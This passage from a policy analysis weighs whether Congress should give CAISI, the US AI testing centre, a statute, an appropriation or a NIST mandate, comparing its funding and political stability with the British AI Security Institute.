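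On those numbers, the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would give CAISI about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The $100 million that Representative Jay Obernolte wanted would put it slightly ahead. The British institute grew larger because ministers wanted it to and funded it, and Congress could do the same for CAISI in the next spending bill. So a testing body doesn't get its capacity from an authorising statute.

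Britain's experience also bears on survival, though less directly. A Conservative government created the institute, and the Labour government that replaced it in July 2024 kept it, changing "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. Such a transition is easier in Britain than in the United States. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so a minister's promise of money is fairly reliable, and most senior civil servants stay in their posts when the government changes. An American centre has to deal with a separate Congress and, after each change of president, new political appointees. The United States may therefore need a law to get the stability that Britain gets from these arrangements.

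### How well the premises hold up

The case for continued government testing is strong, and it doesn't depend on any particular bill. Two very different administrations have wanted the tests, and private companies cannot match the government's knowledge of weapons and foreign intelligence. There is good evidence that independent, published testing is at risk without a statute, but only weak evidence that all government testing might stop.

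Whether a statute would reduce the risk depends on its wording. A law that required tests of the leading American models and publication by a deadline would secure much of what CAISI has lost or might lose. A law that only named the centre would mostly protect it from closure, which no recent administration has attempted.

The drawbacks of authorisation also depend on the bill's text. They are small for a stand-alone bill with flexible definitions, but could be very large for one that permanently displaced state laws in exchange for a regulator that a later president might leave unstaffed.

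The premise that no easier method would work as well is the weakest of the five. Appropriations text is a better way to raise CAISI's budget, and Congress could preserve the testing by requiring NIST to do it, without naming the centre. Unlike either of these, a well-drafted authorising statute can keep the team and its duties together for more than a year, but supporters first have to get those duties into the bill.
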